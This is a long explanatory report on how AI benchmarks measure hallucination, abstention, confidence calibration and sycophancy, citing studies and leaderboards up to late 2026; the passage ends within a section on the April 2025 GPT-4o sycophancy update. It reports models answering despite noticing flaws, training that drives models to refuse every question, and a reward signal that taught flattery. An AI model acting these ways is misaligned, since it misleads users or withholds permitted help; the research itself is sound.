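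A model might ignore the penalty because it can't estimate how likely it is to be right, or because it doesn't act on its estimate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried to separate these explanations. They asked ten models for their confidence, then discarded every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. So the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but weren't acting on it. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so the models were still so overconfident that they would have scored higher by never answering.

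A model's confidence has some influence on whether it answers a question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that four models' stated confidence helped predict which questions they would decline. But models seem to lack a reliable way of adjusting that decision to the stakes.

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the rule either. Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, whereas models following the rule would abstain at least as often at the higher threshold.

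Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four larger or different models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points. These results may not apply to the leading commercial models, but they show that a tester needs to try several thresholds. With a single result, the tester can't tell whether a model is responding to the stakes or to the wording.

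### Does training follow the incentive?

The proof about guessing shows what a score rewards, not how a model came to behave as it does. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They can have an indirect effect when developers use them to choose between models or training methods. The effect is more direct if a benchmark also supplies training rewards. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of GSM8K, where a model in training gets no reward for a reply without a number that matches the reference answer. Kalai and colleagues show that a useful fix can lower accuracy, but they don't document a developer rejecting one for that reason.

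There is better evidence that penalties change behaviour when developers build them into training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics with different penalties for errors:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% |

The first penalty removed nearly half of the errors and lowered accuracy by only about one point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 cut errors by another 3.5 points but also cut right answers by about 25 points. That increase is worthwhile only if an error does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance,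 particularly in larger models.

Training can also make a model refuse every question, as Mohamadi and colleagues found when they used a penalty of 20 in a separate experiment with logic puzzles. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) explains how this can happen. If a model loses points on average by answering, it can improve its score by refusing everything. As refusals approach 100%, the training signals that could make it answer again fade. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In experiments, language models stopped answering questions within ten training steps, even though they could still solve them.

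Under an open rubric, a single model must adjust to whatever penalty the question states, which is harder still. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model, but it adjusted only weakly, though in the right direction, and did not match models trained for one penalty each. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two thresholds and found that it didn't apply others consistently. At a threshold of 75%, which was not in its training, it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. Both studies used small models, and a large developer might do better.

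### Which penalty should a test use?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot a question almost never say how serious a mistake would be. They also note that how serious an error is depends on the context. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but a made-up capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous.

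The threshold can be very high. In the earlier example with a $5 check and a $500 error, using an answer unchecked makes sense only if the chance of an error is below 1%, which corresponds to a penalty of 99. When the task is suggesting titles for a talk, the right penalty is 0. The harm from an error can also vary between questions within the same product, and *UtilityBench* (2026) says existing measures of abstention do not solve this problem.

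No single model is likely to be best for all these uses. On the logic puzzles, the version that Mohamadi and colleagues trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors were not penalized, but −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The version trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. A buyer would therefore learn more from scores at several penalties than from one score based on someone else's choice of penalty.

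In a Live Science reply to the original proposal, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would harm the user experience. This is a stronger objection to high thresholds in chatbots than in tests, since a company can test a model at 75% and choose a lower threshold for its product. But if users do prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", companies will have a reason to favour guessing whatever the benchmarks reward.

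### Tests that penalise errors

Some developers and researchers now deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card (a report on the model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" of right answers minus wrong ones, a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to evaluate products that look up documents before they answer, so a product should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. The researchers don't tell the products about the penalty, so that they can measure how often each one abstains as sold. This is probably more useful to a buyer than knowing how well a product follows a scoring rule that users won't include in their prompts.

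Penalizing wrong answers doesn't always change how models rank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared 31 models on multiple-choice questions under several scoring schemes borrowed from education, and the ranking under negative marking was similar to the ranking by ordinary accuracy. This may be because the penalty is small. On a question with n options, an error loses 1/(n − 1) points, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 1/n. With four options that is 25%, the chance of guessing correctly at random, so a model with any useful information should still answer. Heavier penalties could separate the models more.

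Most of these tests are separate from the leaderboards in the 2025 survey. OpenAI argues that new tests of this kind will have little effect while hundreds of other tests still reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks need to change their scoring.

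## Do capable models decline questions they cannot answer?

Penalties for wrong answers make abstaining worthwhile, but a model also has to identify the questions it should decline. Some questions have no definite answer because they leave out a necessary detail or rest on a mistake. Others have an answer, but the model lacks the information to give it. Researchers have separate tests for these two kinds of question.

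### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight. A model that silently assumes 20 kg will answer 100 mg, which is twice the prescribed dose for a 10 kg dog. A better reply would ask for the weight or explain how to work out the dose.

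The researchers, a team at Meta, identified six situations that call for abstention. The dog is their example, and the others here are illustrations.

| Situation | Example | Problem with a definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| No known answer | What did Shakespeare eat on his wedding day? | No record exists |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | He won only one |
| Missing context | How much prednisone should I give my dog, at 5 mg/kg? | The dose depends on the dog's weight |
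| Unclear intent | What is the population of Georgia? | It could be the country or the US state |
| Outdated information | Who holds the marathon world record? | The record may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective question | Is Paris a nicer city than Rome? | It depends on the person |

The list isn't complete, and the situations can overlap. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, to include caveats and partial answers. A model that tells the owner to multiply the dog's weight by 5 has arguably abstained, and is more helpful than one that just says "I don't know". Refusing a dangerous or forbidden request is different from abstaining.

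### Recall, precision and abstaining too often

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. A tester needs both, because a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have perfect recall.

Precision also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. The table compares a test in which half the questions are unanswerable with a product in which 2% are.

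| | Test | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 100 | 20 |
| Appropriate abstentions | 80 | 16 |
| Answerable questions | 100 | 980 |
| Needless abstentions | 5 | 49 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 94% | 25% |

The model behaves the same way in both cases, but in the product three out of four abstentions are needless. A buyer can learn more from the share of answerable questions that a model declines, here 5%, because that figure doesn't depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

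Whether 49 needless abstentions are too many depends on how much an error costs. If a person's help costs $5 and an unnoticed error costs $500, as before, the 65 abstentions would cost $325 and prevent $8,000 in losses. If an error cost only $10, they would prevent $160 in losses, and the company would do better to let the model answer everything.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of professional work called GDPval-AA. The company tells agents that they can't interact with the user and should make reasonable assumptions and record them. These instructions are sensible if a person will review the work, but they prevent the test from showing whether an agent would ask a question if it could.

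### What AbstentionBench found in 2025

Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those with at least some questions that a model should decline to answer. They also adapted three well-known mathematics and science tests, including GSM8K, by copying problems that give background before the final question and deleting the background from the copies. For instance, "A baker makes 40 loaves and sells 25. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" The finished benchmark has 20 datasets and over 35,000 questions.

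Deleting the context makes it clear that the model should abstain, but it also produces questions that few people would ask. Real users are more likely to leave out one detail, as the dog's owner did, and a single missing detail is probably harder to notice. The original problems are also public, so a model that saw them in training may be able to fill in the missing numbers.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The sample came from two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it doesn't show how well the judge handled replies from reasoning models.

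The team tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well behind the leading models. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Precision was generally high, so the main problem was that models answered questions they should have declined.

Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Average recall barely changed between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention either. More accurate models tended to abstain more on the altered GSM8K problems, but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training.

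Contrary to their expectations, the researchers found that reasoning made models worse at spotting unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects this kind of training is meant to improve. When the team let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, it solved more problems, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

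Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards are responsible. They looked at Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most situations during the first two stages, though it got worse on questions with missing context. It then fell after the final stage. Like the GSM8K training described earlier, that stage rewards only answers that a program can check.

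Two pairs of open models are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning, and the 24% figure may not hold for the reasoning models of late 2026, whose developers may have added unanswerable questions to the training. The team also wrote a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision, but the team doubts that it fixes the underlying weakness.

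### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have missed the problem, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues saw signs of the latter, since reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

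One study tested models on competition mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by removing key information or adding unrealistic conditions. Although the models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, they did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In the remaining cases, they either invented what was missing, such as a $9.99 handling charge that one model added, or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

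Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model could correctly reply "I don't know" at one of these points. The models could often explain the flaw in the question as well, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers asked them why the question was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

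They also trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the numbers a model computes internally as it reasons. For most of the models, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time by the end of the reasoning. Those models therefore contained the information, although this doesn't prove that they were using it.

The researchers used the classifier to build software that monitors the model's internal signals as it reasons and encourages the model to abstain when those signals suggest that the problem has no solution.

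| Model | Abstention on unsolvable problems, before and after | Accuracy on solvable problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

The large gains, with little loss of accuracy, support the idea that these models often fail to act on information they already have. But a buyer can't apply this fix to most commercial models, because it requires access to their internal computations.

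Larger models abstained more often in this study, while AbstentionBench found that size made little difference. The two results may not conflict, because AbstentionBench's finding was an average over 20 datasets, and on its altered GSM8K problems the more accurate models did abstain more. Results also vary a lot between tests of the same kind. Qwen3-8B abstained on 47% of the unsolvable competition problems but on 80% of a set of simpler unsolvable word problems.

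### AA-Omniscience and its three measures

The more recent *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions that do have answers. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as business, health, law and software. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources, and the team filtered them to be hard for leading models. The models have no web access and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

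A second model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The grader would mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and would record a reply that admits uncertainty as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three measures are:

- **Accuracy** = c / (c + p + i + a)
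- **Hallucination rate** = i / (p + i + a)
- **Net score** = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score is the penalty scheme from the previous section with a penalty of 1. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Here are two imaginary models on 100 questions, with no partly correct answers:

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
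| Wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Declined | 20 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 20 / 40 = 50% | 5 / 50 = 10% |
| Net score | 40 | 45 |

The cautious model has the higher net score, although it answers fewer questions and may have less knowledge. The bold model's hallucination rate of 50% is the share of questions it answered wrongly among those it did not answer correctly. This is easily confused with the share of its answers that were wrong, which is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

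A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all of the questions. The net score is harder to exploit this way, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in their first test.

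### Three leaders on 1 November 2026

A newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions. On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each of three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

The published figures let us calculate how differently the first two behave. Fable got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 of every 32 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

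Fable gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if errors are harmless, but Carbon is better once an error does a little more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Both models had the same instruction to answer only when confident, so the difference probably reflects how their developers trained them.

Argon's low hallucination rate doesn't mean it knows more than other models. It was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't have been above about 49%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it sixth on its Intelligence Index, a combined measure of capability, with 50 points against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who chose a model by this index would have passed over the one least likely to make up an answer, even though the hallucination rate counts for 5% of the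 index.

### How much has improved since November 2025?

Scores on the new version are not comparable with older scores, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published. The September 2026 results are from the original set, so they can be compared more fairly with the first results.

| | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best net score | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
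| Highest accuracy | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |

At first, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached a net score of 13, The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, led Artificial Analysis' table with 33 in March 2026.

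Other causes may explain part of the rise. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading in August, which slightly raised scores on the tests it updated, including this one. Developers could also have trained on the 600 public questions, which make up a tenth of the set. Neither seems likely to account for a gain of 39 points.

Much of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in 2026, made far fewer errors than its counterparts in 2025 because it could answer many more of the questions. When it did not have the right answer, it was about as likely as they were to give a wrong one. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% in 2025, and GPT-5, which was equally accurate, had a rate of 81%. Fable's accuracy and net score of 43 in September imply a rate of about 73%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable, since the questions it still misses are harder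 than the ones the older models missed.

The Gemini 4 models show that a leading developer can greatly reduce this rate. But every question in AA-Omniscience has a short, definite answer, so the results don't show whether these models would notice a false premise or ask for the dog's weight. The November figures also predate Claude Fable 5.2.

The hallucination rates apply to difficult questions answered from memory, and everyday questions are often easier. In a product with web search, a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer instead of only declining. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit such products particularly well. The best example in their first results was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

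## Does a system's stated confidence show when it is wrong?

A hallucination rate describes a system's errors over a whole test, but a user needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong. Developers can attach a confidence figure, such as 85%, to each answer so that people can decide which ones to check.

### Where confidence figures come from

One source of a confidence estimate is the probability that a language model assigns to each token it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but only in that exact wording. For example, a model asked where Feynman was born may divide its probability between "Queens, New York" and "New York City". Each answer then looks doubtful, although most people would accept either. The method is also hard to apply to an agent's work over dozens of steps, and many commercial models don't give users these probabilities.

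Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If 7 out of 10 match, the confidence is 70%. This works with any model, but ten runs cost ten times as much as one. It also misses repeated mistakes, since a system that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 100%.

The easiest way to find out how confident a model is in its work is to ask it for a percentage. Rabanser and colleagues did this in their Princeton study because they considered it the only practical option for most users of leading models. After an agent finished a task, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, taking into account, among other things, whether it had run into errors and whether the task was ambiguous. A model generates this percentage the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a tester has to check it against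 actual results.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers commonly use three measures for this check:

- **Expected calibration error** measures calibration. The tester groups answers with similar confidence and finds the difference between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of the groups. A perfect result is 0.
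- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect result is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect result is 0.

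Suppose two systems each get 80 out of 100 questions right. One reports 80% confidence in every answer, while the other reports 90% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

| | Flat system | Sorting system |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.026 |

The flat system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which 20 answers are wrong, so its owner would have to check all 100 to find them. The owner of the sorting system could check only the 20 answers at 30% confidence.

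The sorting system's calibration is also easy to fix. Once its owner has seen enough results, they can treat 90% as nearly certain and 30% as almost certainly wrong. They can't do this with the flat system, because it gives every answer the same figure.

Calibration still matters to anyone who takes the percentages literally. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical software team that automatically blocks a code change when an agent is more than 85% confident that the change contains a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the team will block many good changes.

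A system gets its best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the system reports c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c equals p. But the second term depends on how uncertain the result is, so Brier scores are hard to compare between systems with different accuracy.

### Calibration improved more than discrimination

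Besides the better calibration mentioned earlier, Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, the airline test, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Their tracker subtracts the calibration error and Brier score from 1, so higher numbers are better. These τ-bench results come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages:

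| Agent | Released | Accuracy | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The researchers suggest that post-training has become better at reducing overconfidence. But an agent that always reports 90% confidence will also become better calibrated if it solves more tasks, and the figures in the table fit this second explanation. If the three agents were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 88%, 88% and 91%, so it hardly changed while accuracy rose by 59 points.

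GAIA provides better evidence of restraint. The best-calibrated agent there, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, solved 68.5% of the tasks with a calibration error of only 0.03, so its average confidence must have been within about three percentage points of its accuracy.

Across the 15 agents on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, AUROC ranges from 0.57 to 0.80. The most accurate agent, which is Gemini 3.5 Flash according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, has the lowest AUROC. The least accurate agent, which solved 12.9% of the tasks, has an AUROC of 0.73.

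| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Calibration | AUROC | 1 − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash's results are close to what an agent would get by reporting nearly 100% confidence on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability by the Brier score alone, so Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 tie at 0.80. GPT-5.5 makes more mistakes, but its confidence is much more useful for finding them.

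The Brier scores are also less impressive than they look. For 12 of the 15 agents, a program that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the agent's overall accuracy, would have scored better. The program would have to be given that accuracy in advance, and its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers think agents can judge their success more easily on τ-bench because the simulated customer may react to a mistake. An agent that finds a wrong figure on the web gets no such reaction.

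### High success and low confidence on CORE-Bench

The errors in τ-bench were mostly due to overconfidence, but agents can also be far too cautious. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents on CORE-Bench, which requires reproducing a scientific paper's results from its code and data. They ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five times each on 39 tasks and asked for a confidence figure at the end of each run.

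The agents succeeded in 93% of the runs, but their average confidence was only 32.1%. That implies a calibration error of at least 0.6 across all the runs. None of the agents appeared to do better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures.

The agents reported lower confidence when more of their commands had failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. An agent can still reproduce a result correctly after trying several versions of a software package to find one that works. Nadgir and colleagues followed the Princeton framework, whose prompt tells agents to consider errors during the task. If they used similar wording, the prompt may have encouraged agents to give these errors too much weight.

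A success rate of 93% leaves about 14 failures per agent in 195 runs, and several of those may be repeated failures on the same task. With so few failures, discrimination is hard to measure precisely, so the study could have missed a modest ability to spot mistakes. The study also covered models from only one company, all using the same scaffold.

A correction to a system's stated confidence that suits one kind of work may not suit another. GPT-5.2 was overconfident on τ-bench's airline tasks and underconfident on CORE-Bench's scientific tasks. Lowering its confidence to fit the airline tasks would have made its stated confidence on the scientific tasks even less accurate.

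### Confidence reports that carry no information

Before psychologists interpret a personality questionnaire, they often check the answers for patterns that would make them meaningless, such as "true" to every question. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions and, after each answer, asked the model whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct.

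A model failed the check if it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdrew at least half of its right ones, or withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones. It also failed if it withdrew at least half of the answers that nearly all the models kept. Four models failed. Cacioli then measured the correlation between keeping an answer and being right, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Model | Correlation |
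|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 1B | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 0.05 |
| Average of the 16 models that passed | 0.18 |

For three of the four models, keeping an answer was almost no indication that it was right. Qwen 80B Think, for example, kept 97.4% of its wrong answers.

DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw right answers and keep wrong ones. On 37% of the questions it got right, it withdrew the answer but also bet that the answer was correct, so it may have misunderstood what withdrawing meant. In principle, a user could reverse its choices and get a better signal of which answers were right than the average model gave, but only if the pattern held for other questions and wordings.

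Passing the check does not show that a model's confidence is useful. Cacioli tried the check on eight artificial response patterns, and a program that kept 80% of its answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct, passed. The 16 real models that passed had a weak average correlation of 0.18, and two of them had no statistically significant positive correlation. Cacioli set some of the thresholds using the same 20 models and says the results need to be replicated on others.

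The results also depend on the task and on how the tester asks about confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices carried no information in this study, but its percentages had an AUROC of 0.72 on GAIA. GPT-5.4 passed Cacioli's check, but its percentages were no better than chance on CORE-Bench. A buyer therefore needs results from the kind of work the system will do, using the same confidence question as the product.

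### Wrong answer keys can look like overconfidence

A system can also look overconfident because the test contains errors. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and solves 90 of them, but the answer key is wrong for 10 of those 90. The grader records only 80 successes, so the system appears to have a calibration error of 0.1 even though it is perfectly calibrated.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the 26 usable τ-bench tasks explains what was wrong with the other 24. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and some required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. An agent that correctly refused to cancel and reported high confidence would have counted as both wrong and overconfident.

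An earlier set of 13 agents averaged a calibration score of 0.54 on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original test. On the 26 usable tasks, the average was 0.68. Average AUROC only rose from 0.55 to 0.56, so the faulty tasks explain some of the apparent overconfidence but not why the agents' confidence was so poor at separating successes from failures.

The effect varied between agents. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting had an AUROC of 0.62 on all 50 tasks and 0.75 on the usable ones, according to Princeton University's two *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* pages. Wrong answer keys do not explain all of these changes, because some of the excluded tasks were ambiguous, and a good agent should have been less confident on those.

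Wrong answer keys can matter more when agents rarely fail. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 faulty tasks in the original CORE-Bench and corrected the benchmark before their test, but they say they did not search exhaustively for errors. If two of the 39 tasks still had wrong keys, they could account for 10 of an agent's roughly 14 failures. The agent's confidence could not reveal those failures, because the agent would have made no mistake.

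### Sending doubtful cases to a person

The main practical use of confidence is to decide which cases a system handles alone and which go to a person. This is called selective use, or selective prediction. It works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Suppose the owners of the flat and sorting systems each send their system's 20 least confident answers out of 100 to a person, who charges $5 per answer and corrects any mistakes. The flat system's answers all have the same confidence, so its owner has to pick 20 at random. The table adds a third system that is also right 80 times in 100 but has an AUROC of 0.72, the same as GPT-5.5's on τ-bench.

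| | Flat system | Middling system | Sorting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Wrong answers sent to a person | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| Right answers sent to a person | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Errors left among the other 80 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Total cost if an error costs $20 | $420 | $280 | $100 |
| Total cost if an error costs $500 | $8,100 | $4,600 | $100 |

With the flat system, the unchecked answers are still only 80% right. The person reduced errors only by checking a fifth of the work. If each error costs $20, the owner would save money by checking nothing, since all 20 errors would cost $400.

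Whether the middling system's confidence is good enough for a job depends on what an error costs. If an error costs $20, sending 20 answers to a person brings the total cost to $280, compared with $400 for checking nothing and $500 for checking everything. If an error costs $500, the nine remaining errors would cost $4,500, so the owner should pay $500 to have all 100 answers checked.

Rabanser and colleagues plotted how accuracy changed as they kept only each agent's most confident results. On GAIA, most agents improved modestly, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 did particularly well. On τ-bench, they describe most agents' results as indistinguishable from random selection, with modest success only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

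This assessment of τ-bench is less favorable than the improvement in AUROC suggests. There is too little data to tell which is right, because GPT-5.5's failures amount to only about five of the 26 tasks.

The Princeton and CORE-Bench researchers asked for confidence after the agent had finished, which is early enough for a person to check a report but too late to stop a wrong refund. For actions that are hard to undo, the owner needs a confidence figure before the agent acts, and that figure may be more or less informative than one given afterwards. When Cacioli compared questions asked before and after an answer, 12 of the 20 models gave inconsistent results on his validity checks.

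## Why can tests and user ratings miss sycophancy?

A sycophantic model sometimes gives wrong answers because they fit what the user seems to want. It may give up a correct diagnosis when the user objects, or praise a weak business plan because its owner sounds proud of it. Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal this behavior, and users may not report it because they often like the replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic model that had done well in both tests and user ratings.

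### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of the case. On 24 April, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had checked it in four ways before the release:

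| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert trials | Experienced staff talked with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not track sycophancy |
| A/B tests | A small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |

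OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work was part of the release process, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few testers' impressions, and it released the update because trial users had responded well.

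By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its release notes would also cover small updates and list known limitations.

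### How a thumbs-up can reward flattery

In the last part of training, a model writes replies and developers score them with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But people can click as soon as they read a reply, before they know whether its advice works.

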